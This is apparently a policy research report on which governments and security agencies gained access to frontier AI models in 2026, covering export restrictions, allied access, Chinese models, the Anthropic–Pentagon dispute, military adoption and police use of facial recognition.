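The government could also restrict access without an order. The South China Morning Post (2026) reports in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* that OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners.

### Allied demands and the British reversal

Allies had lost access along with everyone else. Some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview during the shutdown, but ENISA did not, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

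Allies were still frustrated when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, although the restrictions had ended by then. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes European governments demanding access while building their own military AI. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over AI models. Officials expected the summit's closing statement to mention AI only briefly, and a former NATO cyber official explained that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on.

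In September the White House asked American developers to let US agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, describes this as an order to stop sharing the latest models with British officials, and says that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1 in response. By 11 October the White House had reportedly backed down after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. The ban showed that one of America's closest allies could lose access with little warning, although it did not necessarily affect what British intelligence services could use, because the institute tests models for safety.

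| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| April and May | About 50 organisations, nearly all American or British, could use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, including NATO and ENISA |
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, but some early users kept Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | More than 100 American institutions could use Mythos 5 |
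| 30 June | Commerce no longer required a licence for either model |
| September | ENISA had Mythos 5, but Britain's AI Security Institute lost early access to new models |
| October | The institute reportedly regained access, and security teams anywhere on Anthropic's approved list could use Mythos 5.1 |
| 30 November | Approved US public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud |

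As of December, access depends mostly on Anthropic's vetting. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. ENISA received access to Mythos 5 to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026), which is more limited than routine use. American agencies have a further advantage. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes a version for US government customers, hosted on an Amazon cloud that American citizens operate. It is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on data covered by US arms-export rules.

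### Does alliance, democracy or capacity explain who got in?

The 15 countries named in June allow a rough test. The table covers the 178 countries in V-Dem's classification other than the United States. Allies are the other 31 NATO members plus Australia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand.

| | US allies on the list | Other countries on the list |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 largest economies after the United States | 9 of 9 | 1 of 5 |
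| All other countries | 4 of 28 | 1 of 136 |

Alliance and economic size together predict well which countries were on the list. Every ally with a large economy was on it, but of the other large economies (Brazil, China, India, Mexico and Russia), only India was. Size probably matters because of how Anthropic chose its partners. Large economies have more companies whose failure would affect 100 million people.

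Alliance alone also predicts which countries were on the list better than democracy alone. Thirteen of the 37 allies were on the list (35%), compared with 14 of the 86 democracies (16%). About 1% of non-allies and 1% of autocracies were on it.

But only a few countries help distinguish between the two explanations, and they don't all support the same one. Switzerland, a democracy without a US defence treaty, was admitted. Brazil, a large democracy, was not, though it signed the 1947 Rio Treaty with the United States and some people would count it as an ally. Turkey, a NATO member that V-Dem counts as an autocracy, was not admitted either. India was admitted, although V-Dem also counts it as an autocracy and it has no defence treaty with the United States. Perhaps the admitted countries are best described as those that Washington and Anthropic both considered friendly, which is hard to measure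 in advance.

State capacity on its own explains little. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Singapore are among the world's best-run states, and none of them was on the list. China has plenty of capable engineers and officials, but Anthropic refused the Chinese request.

The test has other weaknesses. Most of the new partners were companies, so a country's presence on the list doesn't mean its security agencies had the model. Anthropic also said there were more than 15 countries, so the list is missing at least one. A country that was not on the list may never have asked for access.

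None of the three factors would have predicted the restrictions that followed. The June order shut out British and Chinese users alike, and the first exemptions went only to American organisations. In September Britain lost access despite being a democracy, a capable state and a close ally. America's larger allies are the best first guess for which governments will be admitted to the next programme, but they could later lose access.

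### Chinese open-weight models

In the 2010s, governments that could not buy armed drones from the United States could buy them from China, and later from Turkey. China is also the main alternative supplier of AI models. Its companies publish the best open-weight models. US export rules have not restricted such models because nobody can control their spread once they are public, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

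A delay of some months matters little for translation or summarising reports. Slow procurement can also delay an agency longer than a refusal does. If open-weight models are six months behind American ones and a refused agency installs one in three months, its model will be equivalent to a nine-month-old American one. An agency with full access but a two-year approval process will get an older model.

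The delay matters more in cyber operations, where the side that finds a flaw first can exploit it or fix it. An executive at the American contractor Booz Allen, which used Mythos to review its own code, says that finding such flaws "remains a clear U.S. advantage", though he has some interest in saying so because his company sells cybersecurity services to the US government. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If one of them publishes its model, American control over who has this ability will have lasted little more than a year.

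China may also start to restrict its AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

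The U.S. Commerce Department's June order counted using a model over the internet as an export. The Chinese draft would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but it would cover installing a restricted model abroad.

The Chinese approach is more generous to most customers, but it may be less so to security agencies, because few intelligence services would send their secrets to a server in China. They would want to run the model on their own computers, which would require either a model that is already public or a Chinese licence. The exemption for public technology covers the models that governments can download today, but it does not oblige Chinese companies to publish future ones.

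### Computers, national models and the cloud

A government that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte of memory. Holding the model takes 1,000 gigabytes, or ten chips with 100 gigabytes each, and answering questions takes additional memory. If 12 of these chips can run 100 AI agents at once, an agency that wants 10,000 agents will need 1,200 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $36 million, and the agency would also have to pay for a building and electricity.

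These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that money is not the main obstacle for most governments. Germany is paying several times as much for a single SeaGuardian drone. A poor country could probably afford to run a model for a few hundred analysts but would struggle to run thousands of AI agents, which may become agencies' heaviest use of frontier AI.

A government that can afford chips may still struggle to get them. Nvidia, an American company, makes many of the best ones, and the US government restricts their export to some countries. A government that switches from an American model to a Chinese one may therefore still depend on an American supplier. The Chinese company Huawei also makes chips, but far fewer than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only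 about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. If China is short of chips, it will probably have few to spare for foreign armies.

Some governments would rather have models built at home. Fortune (2026) reported that the June shutdown had set off a rush for nationally controlled AI in countries that already saw their dependence on American technology as a weakness. The French developer Mistral has formed an alliance with the German defence company Helsing to build military AI. Building a model at home keeps a foreign government from ordering it cut off, but it takes far more computing power than running someone else's. European models are also well behind the best American ones, so for now a European army has to choose between the most capable model and one it can be sure of keeping.

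Renting a model through a cloud company is the easiest route but gives the least independence. Some cloud companies will run the service from a data centre in the customer's country. That keeps the data at home, but it probably wouldn't protect the customer from another order like the one in June, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies also have values, which can put them in conflict with their own government. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

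The government has a reasonable case. Armed forces answer to elected leaders, Congress and the courts, and an unelected company arguably should not be able to veto lawful operations. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that the supplier won't change its behavior during a war.

Anthropic also has a reasonable case. Companies normally decide what they sell and on what terms, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. The law also allows some kinds of surveillance that were harmless mainly because they required too many people, and AI removes that limit. Even someone who thinks the Pentagon was right to reject the conditions might think it should simply have walked away, since labelling a company a security risk can drive away its other customers and scare its competitors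 into silence.

The courts have disagreed. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

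The Pentagon worries that Anthropic could switch off or alter a model it depends on for security, much as US allies worry that Washington could. The Pentagon can do more about this risk because it has several American developers to choose from. Anthropic's conditions may therefore affect which model the US military uses more than whether it uses one. Even after the designation, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was among the agencies testing Anthropic's Mythos by July.

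### Other developers' terms

Other developers have mostly relaxed their rules on military use. OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company dropped that wording but kept a ban on developing weapons. Until February 2025, Google's AI Principles ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic made exceptions for some government agencies in 2024 but kept its bans on censorship, disinformation campaigns, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons.

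Companies sometimes set stricter terms for police than for soldiers. In May 2024 Microsoft barred American police departments from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition, although it sells cloud services to the Pentagon. This fits the idea that democratic values restrain surveillance at home more than operations abroad, although a company, rather than voters or courts, imposed this restraint.

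Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. It later extended the exception to several US allies but not to China. Also in November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had already built a military intelligence tool on an older Llama model. Meta said this broke its rules, but it had no way to take the model back.

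## Which security agencies use frontier AI so far, and how deeply?

The US military is the heaviest documented user of frontier AI. More than half of its staff have tried a leading model on the Pentagon's own platform, and about one in six use it almost every day. China's army is also buying language models, but its tenders don't show what its staff actually use. France has signed an agreement with a French supplier. In the United States, at least, agencies have found it much easier to buy models than to build their work around them.

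### The best-documented cases

Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, reviewed military AI in the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and India. V-Dem classifies the United States, France and Britain as democracies, India and Russia as electoral autocracies, and China as a closed autocracy. But all six are major military powers, so they are weak evidence about small or poor states.

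The table combines their findings with procurement records, official statements and press reports. It covers only language models and the agents built on them.

| State | Agency | Model or supplier | Task | Furthest stage on record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defence Department | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | Office work | Routine use (September 2026) | Officials' statements, interviews with staff |
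| United States | Defence Department | Claude, later ChatGPT and Grok | Processing targets | Integration (2026) | Officials' statements, no published data |
| United States | National Security Agency | Anthropic's Mythos | Probably cybersecurity | Testing (July 2026) | Press reports |
| France | Armed forces | Mistral | Maritime surveillance first | Purchase agreement (January 2026) | Press reports of an official agreement |
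| China | Army | DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek | Various military software | Tenders, probably some purchases (2025–26) | Procurement documents |
| Russia | Armed forces | Not named | Analysing reports and intercepts | Expected | Analysts' assessments |

France created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024 and plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. Its framework agreement with Mistral covers models, software and services. The armed forces are starting with maritime surveillance and plan to expand into intelligence, cyber operations and networks. Framework agreements usually set the terms for later orders, so this one is weak evidence of how much the forces use Mistral's models.

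Grantland and colleagues do not mention any language models in their accounts of Britain and India. They describe Britain's strategy documents and its trials of uncrewed aircraft, and India's use of AI to combine sensor data during a 2025 crisis with Pakistan. Because they were reviewing national policies, the omission is not evidence that British or Indian intelligence services don't use frontier models.

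Israel and Ukraine are well known for military AI, but their most famous systems are not frontier AI. Israel's Lavender and Gospel use satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to help choose targets. Many Ukrainian drones use image recognition to stay on a target after losing contact with the pilot. We can infer little from these systems about how widely either country uses frontier AI.

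### Half a million daily users

The Pentagon set up a task force in 2023 to look for uses of generative AI, and it found more than 180, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). At the start of the second Trump administration, only about 80,000 people in the department used such tools. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The platform started with Google's Gemini, and it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

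By late September, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 were using it nearly every day, according to a senior official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Those are 57% and 17% of the department's 3 million personnel. The estimate of near-daily users is rough, but even half as many would count as routine use.

The total is probably out of date. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that another top official gave a higher figure that same week for users in a single week, and a platform can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. The total had already reached almost 1.7 million by 2 July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). It had been 1.5 million less than two weeks earlier, so it probably kept growing over the rest of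 the summer.

Much of the work is administrative. The Pentagon offers ChatGPT for unclassified planning, policy and logistics documents, and staff can set it up to do repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. Officials have also boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes how a dedicated task force helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division fit the platform into their work.

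It is less clear how many staff use real AI agents. A senior official said in the spring that the workforce had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. But in September another official complained to a reporter, "I can't build agents," and also could not connect the platform to other software or an email inbox. Both accounts might be true if some staff have features that others lack, or if many of the 100,000 are chatbots with saved instructions. A chatbot that can't act in other software is not an AI agent in the sense used here.

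The same official pays for Claude at home and claims to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but it shows how an agency can have many users who make only shallow use of AI. Someone who pastes text into a chat window every day counts as a daily user, just like someone whose model can read the files, draft the reply and update the records.

Some managers are trying to change how their staff work, and one official refuses to look at any product that staff haven't run through AI at least once. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A month later it made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental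 requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). The training requirement is better evidence of integration than another million accounts would be, because it changes what the department expects its staff to know.

### Targeting and the switch away from Claude

The US military has integrated language models most deeply in the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform run by Palantir. The platform grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, and more than 100,000 personnel now use it.

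An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said that image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The figures appear in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Steckler, 2026). No method has been published for them, and "processing" a target could mean several different things.

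Even if they are right, faster processing did not produce an equal increase in strikes. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, or about 340 a day, roughly 7% of the number Maven's users could supposedly process daily. Aircraft, munitions or the need for approval probably limited the campaign more than targeting software did. Steckler also points out that the strikes had limited success in achieving the war's strategic aims.

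The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and told staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. By 10 September, it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven had switched months earlier. Emil Michael, the official who oversaw the switch, said users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had an obvious reason to present the switch as a success.

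The switch away from Claude took more than six months, so Claude was part of systems that the Pentagon could not simply turn off. But Maven kept working with other models. The military seems to have integrated Maven deeply while keeping the model inside it replaceable. An agency that can replace its model loses less when a supplier withdraws, if it has another supplier. Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

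The difference between Maven and GenAI.mil suggests that parts of the Pentagon integrate frontier AI faster when they already have organised data and trained users. Maven had been organising military data for years and had trained users before Claude was added. Most offices on GenAI.mil started with a chat window and have not yet connected it to their own records. Officials also plan to offer frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks, but that alone won't connect the models to each office's records.

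### Why a rich buyer integrates slowly

American agencies outside the Pentagon have also struggled to turn access into use. On 10 June 2026, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology leaders had no clear direction on how to obtain Mythos and use it on their networks. They lacked this direction even though their government had more control over the model than any other. The Commerce Department issued its export order two days later, which probably made planning harder.

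Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight barriers to military AI, using autonomous drones as the main example. He expects software to be easier to build and spread than drones but to face many of the same problems. For each barrier, the table adds a counterpart from the Pentagon's use of language models.

| Barrier | In the case of drones | In the case of language models |
|---|---|---|
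| Technical problems | Object-detection software performs about 30% worse on a drone's small computer than in the lab | Models still make mistakes |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopters | One manager had to order staff to try AI |
| Bureaucratic processes | A programme meant to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 delivered hundreds | ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil almost nine months after it opened |
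| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | A dispute over terms forced the Pentagon to change supplier |
| Industrial challenges | American factories can't yet make cheap drones in large numbers | The Pentagon is short of computing power |
| Testing requirements | Poorly tested systems could endanger soldiers and lose their trust | ChatGPT went through months of security testing |
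| Integration | Drones need new doctrine, training and supply chains | Some staff can't connect the model to their email |
| Oversight | People must remain accountable for the use of force | This matters more for targeting than for office work |

ChatGPT's delayed launch on GenAI.mil shows how these barriers can add up. When GenAI.mil opened, officials said ChatGPT would soon follow. In June, OpenAI promised a launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but ChatGPT arrived on August 31 (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

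More money would remove few of these barriers. Congress appropriated about $1 trillion for defence in 2026, the most on record, yet the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that it lacked enough computing capacity, as did the whole industry. The Pentagon may eventually be able to buy enough, but money would help less with its data. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI programme described the service's data as scattered and unlabelled, and people who understand the work have to organise and label them before a model can make full use of them.

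Steckler's account fits adoption-capacity theory, which he draws on. The Pentagon had the money and willing suppliers to buy frontier AI, but not enough organisational capital to integrate it. A government effectiveness score would not have shown that shortage.

However, some of the delay may come from democratic restraint rather than low capacity. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing and oversight without abolishing them, partly because soldiers will use AI more if they trust it. So even within one country, it's hard to tell how much of the delay comes from low organisational capacity and how much from political values. Politics can also change capacity. The Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, along with some of the expertise it needs to buy and manage technology.

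Some projects move quickly. SpektreWorks, a small American company, won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Half a million daily users within ten months is also fast for an organisation of 3 million people. But the Pentagon's integration is slow compared with its own purchases and with its leaders' promise of an "AI-first" force. This report has no equivalent figures for other armed forces, so we can't tell whether the Pentagon is slower than they are.

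Steckler thinks a total war with an equally powerful enemy would weaken most, but not all, of the barriers. Ukraine's experience gives this some support, since its senior leaders resisted cheap drones steered by video until demand from the front line overrode their doubts. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, states at war may integrate it faster than richer states at peace. The threat a state faces would then predict depth of use better than general measures of capacity.

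### What Chinese tenders show

The Chinese army publishes many of its requests for bids, which show part of what it wants to buy. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek use in PRC military and public security systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025 that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. A Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld found references to DeepSeek in a dozen army tenders. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown saw, according to the version of its report in Taipei Times (2025).

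The Chinese military also wants to use models from Alibaba and iFlytek, according to requests described in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). These projects would use Chinese models, unlike ChatBIT, the army-linked tool built on Meta's Llama. Based on documents published over three years, the paper concluded that the Chinese military is actively adopting commercial language models.

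Language models may still be a small part of the army's AI purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, or about 119 a month. If Jamestown's "dozens" means 60 documents in six months, that is ten a month. The comparison is rough because Jamestown counted requests, CSET counted awards, and the counts cover different years. A single tender could also equip one laboratory or a whole command, and a tender for a language model might not name DeepSeek.

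A tender is also only the first step towards using a model. A company has to win the contract and deliver working software, and then officers have to use it. If 80% of tenders led to a contract, 70% of contracts produced working software and half of that software entered routine use, 100 tenders would produce 28 tools in routine use. Nobody outside the Chinese system knows the real percentages, so the number of tenders can't be converted into a number of users.

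American procurement records have similar gaps. For an appendix to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a researcher searched two federal contract databases for terms such as "LLM" and "AI agent". The search probably missed some programmes, because many contracts left out technical details that were classified or commercially sensitive. Officials who announce user numbers and staff who complain to reporters provide a better picture of American use. Without their disclosures, the American and Chinese evidence would look much more alike, so part of the apparent difference between the two militaries comes from how open they are.

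The Chinese army may be quicker than the Pentagon at trying out new products. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of thousands of requests for bids, says the army has embraced prototyping and short acquisition timelines, and recommends that the United States reform its acquisition system in response. But tight deadlines may also lead contractors to add a DeepSeek chatbot to an old product and call it new. Norinco, a state-owned arms company, revealed a combat vehicle powered by DeepSeek in early 2025. Grantland and colleagues caution that China's new AI systems have never been used in combat, so nobody knows how well they work.

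China's leaders have removed more than 100 senior military officers, many over corruption in procurement, which has disrupted the offices that normally approve and supervise purchases. Even so, the military's tenders for DeepSeek tools accelerated through 2025. This suggests that an armed force can start buying language models while its procurement system is in disarray, though using them well may be harder.

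The United States and China have opposite political systems, yet both armed forces turned to commercial language models within a few years of the technology's appearance. China had less choice of supplier, but its own companies had good models to sell. Regime type seems to have affected whose models each country bought more than whether it bought any. Chinese models still depend partly on the United States, because developers trained many of them, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed chips.

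### Patents, armies and national AI use

Larger studies of defence AI mostly cover the years before frontier models were available. Kouakou and Szego (2024), in *Evaluating the integration of artificial intelligence technologies in defense activities*, used patents to compare 33 countries with defence industries from 1990 to 2020. They looked for patents that combined AI with defence technology and counted how often each of 36 AI technologies appeared alongside others. If one patent covers image recognition, radar and missile guidance, for example, image recognition gains two links. They rescaled these counts and combined them into an index:

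*AI level* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₃₆*x*₃₆

Each *x* is a country's score from 0 to 1 on one AI technology, and each *w* is that technology's weight. The weights add up to 1, so the index also runs from 0 to 1.

The United States ranked first by a wide margin, followed by Germany and the United Kingdom. China was in the top ten even though its first such patents date from 2013. Russia ranked thirtieth, and Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Greece ranked last. The average score was 0.03, and the highest was 0.96.

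These scores reflect inventions rather than use, so Saudi Arabia could buy many AI-equipped weapons from abroad and still rank near the bottom. The index also counts total links, which accumulate over time, so it favours large countries and those that started early.

Kouakou and Szego then tested whether countries with better innovation systems put more AI into defence. Their measure of innovation, also based on patents, runs from 0 to 5 and is higher for countries whose inventors work in many fields and build on domestic research. Each extra point was associated with a rise of "about 7%" in the AI index. They probably mean 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, which would be more than twice the average country's score. Countries with higher military spending and larger populations also scored higher. The link with innovation remained when they excluded the United States, when they excluded nuclear powers,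 and when they included only NATO members.

The study includes no measure of regime type, so it can't compare politics with capacity. Military research might also improve a country's innovation system, rather than the other way round. To allow for this, Kouakou and Szego used only the variation in innovation that they could predict from earlier research spending and tax revenue. This works only if tax revenue affects defence AI through innovation alone, so the study can't properly test state capacity either.

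But tax revenue as a share of GDP is a standard measure of state capacity. If capable states are also better at managing military projects, the method will attribute some of that effect to innovation. The two economists report a statistical test that supports their approach, but such a test mainly checks whether the two predictors give consistent answers, so it could miss a flaw they share. The result is good evidence that inventive countries invent more military AI, but it doesn't settle whether the quality of the state also matters.

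Case studies of particular armed forces are a useful supplement, because a good civil service does not guarantee an adaptable army. Estonia is a leader in online public services, but its conservative military and focus on urgent needs slowed its adoption of defence AI. South Korea and Taiwan have advanced technology companies, but these work poorly with the defence sector. In Canada, divisions within the defence organisation almost prevented the armed forces from using AI properly. In late 2023 and early 2024, when these conditions applied, armed forces still mostly used older kinds of AI, but the obstacles are organisational, so they could easily affect frontier AI too.

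At that time, most of 25 countries, ranging from the United States to Iran, were fielding military AI through experiments and single projects, few of which became official programmes. Many also got AI in weapons they bought from the United States or Israel. Frontier AI could spread the same way. NATO uses Maven, for example, and an ally could receive a language model as part of such a platform without signing a contract with the model's developer. A count of contracts with AI companies would miss this adoption.

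*The Jagged Global Economy* found that civilian AI use rises with national income. Richer countries should therefore have more recruits who know how to use AI. But an agency can lag well behind its own staff in using it, as in the case of the American official who works faster at home than at the office.

### A supplier at home

The United States, China and France differ in politics and wealth, but all three have companies that develop well-known general-purpose models, and their armed forces have all turned to those companies. A domestic supplier can work on classified systems more easily, and a foreign government can't order it to stop. So far, having a domestic supplier seems to explain military purchases of language models better than state capacity or regime type does. But domestic deals may also be easier to find, since governments like to announce their support for national companies.

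Governments without a domestic supplier can still buy frontier AI. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center paper by a Harvard study group, argues that general-purpose models have made military AI easier for smaller economies to adopt, because they can license a model instead of building one. If that is right, having a domestic supplier should matter less as more governments sign licences, unless fear of losing access deters them.

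Early evidence suggests that capacity predicts how deeply agencies use frontier AI better than political values do, if capacity means the organisational capacity of the particular agency rather than the wealth or general competence of the state. But most of this evidence comes from the United States, where there are user numbers, staff accounts and a study of the barriers to adoption. It compares Maven with the rest of the Pentagon more than it compares countries.

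The evidence on regime type is weaker still. If only the United States, China and France, of the six countries in Grantland and colleagues' review, had bought language models for their armed forces, the adopters would include two of the three democracies and one of the three autocracies. If three adopters were picked at random from the six countries, at least two would be democracies half the time. One undisclosed purchase by Russia or India would make the two groups equal. The three democracies are also the richest of the six countries per person, so even if all three had adopted and no autocracy had, the comparison could not show whether politics or wealth was responsible.

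## Do political values change how agencies use AI once they have it?

Political values seem to affect how police use AI, mainly through laws and courts. There is much less evidence that they affect how armed forces use it. Governments that sign declarations on responsible military AI build many of the same weapons as those that refuse. Autocracies also restrict AI, though mostly to protect themselves.

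### When surveillance becomes repression

In his 2019 study, Feldstein found AI surveillance under every kind of government, but he argued that the quality of a country's governance is the most important factor in whether its government uses the technology for repression. He judged governance by the country's human rights record, its rule of law and its institutions for holding officials to account.

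This is plausible, but his index records only who has the technology, so it couldn't test the claim. The argument is also partly circular, because a government with a record of abusing people's rights will probably go on abusing them, with or without AI.

Some uses differ sharply between regimes. Moscow's metro surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019, and Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes both cases. Police in London also scan crowds, but not to enforce a dress code. Glukhin won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, a year after Russia stopped recognising the court, so the ruling is more likely to restrain police in Britain, which still recognises it, than in Russia.

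Values could also affect how agencies set up identical software. A system that rates how dangerous people are flags everyone who scores above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more real threats but flags more innocent people. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 of those flagged is a threat. One government might raise the cutoff or check each case by hand, while another might detain everyone flagged.

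### The EU's limits on live facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one of the most detailed attempts to limit police use of AI by law. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder and rape, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

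A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them, so police elsewhere face a complete ban.

The Act is much more permissive about recorded footage. Police can run facial recognition on video after an event, under rules for high-risk systems. The Act also doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service could use software that the Act bars the police from using. Governments have some freedom to decide what counts as national security.

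Hungary tested these limits within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament restricted Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people suspected of petty offences, including attending a banned march. Attending carried only a fine, so it was far too minor an offence for the Act's exceptions. Civil liberties groups said the law broke the Act, but part of the dispute was whether Hungary's system, which compares still images with a database, counts as live. Huge crowds still marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not penalise people for taking part.

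Hungary, which V-Dem counts as an autocracy, was under the same European rules as its democratic neighbours but tried to use the technology against a peaceful march. That supports Feldstein's argument, although it is only one case. The police probably backed down more because of the size of the crowd than because of the AI Act.

### Britain and Belgium

Britain and Belgium are both rich democracies with capable administrations. But British police scan millions of faces a year with facial recognition, while Belgium was the only country in a 2021 survey to have banned the technology.

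Much of the difference comes from whether police can use facial recognition without a specific law allowing it. British police were free to expand its use under their general powers, together with data protection and human rights law. Belgian police tried it at Brussels Airport, but their watchdog stopped the trial in 2019 because no law allowed it.

British courts have imposed some restraint. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policies and later resumed using the technology. The ruling changed how the police used it but didn't end its use, as we would expect if political values shape how agencies use AI.

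Belgium was also less restrained than it appeared. In 2021 its interior minister confirmed that federal police had tried Clearview AI, an American service that searches billions of photos collected from the internet. That trial would not show up in a count of countries with bans.

### Why autocracies limit AI too

China has some of the world's most extensive rules on AI. Since March 2022, it has required major platforms to file details and self-assessments in a national registry if their recommendation systems could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Platforms must update their filings when the systems change, and major updates can trigger a security review. Similar rules for AI-generated video, speech and text require companies to verify users' identities and control content, with human review of politically sensitive functions.

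China's rules therefore restrain companies and their users much more than the police. A count of AI laws might rank China above many democracies, even though a central purpose of these laws is to keep the Communist Party in control of what people see and say. To test whether values restrain security agencies, researchers should count only rules that limit those agencies.

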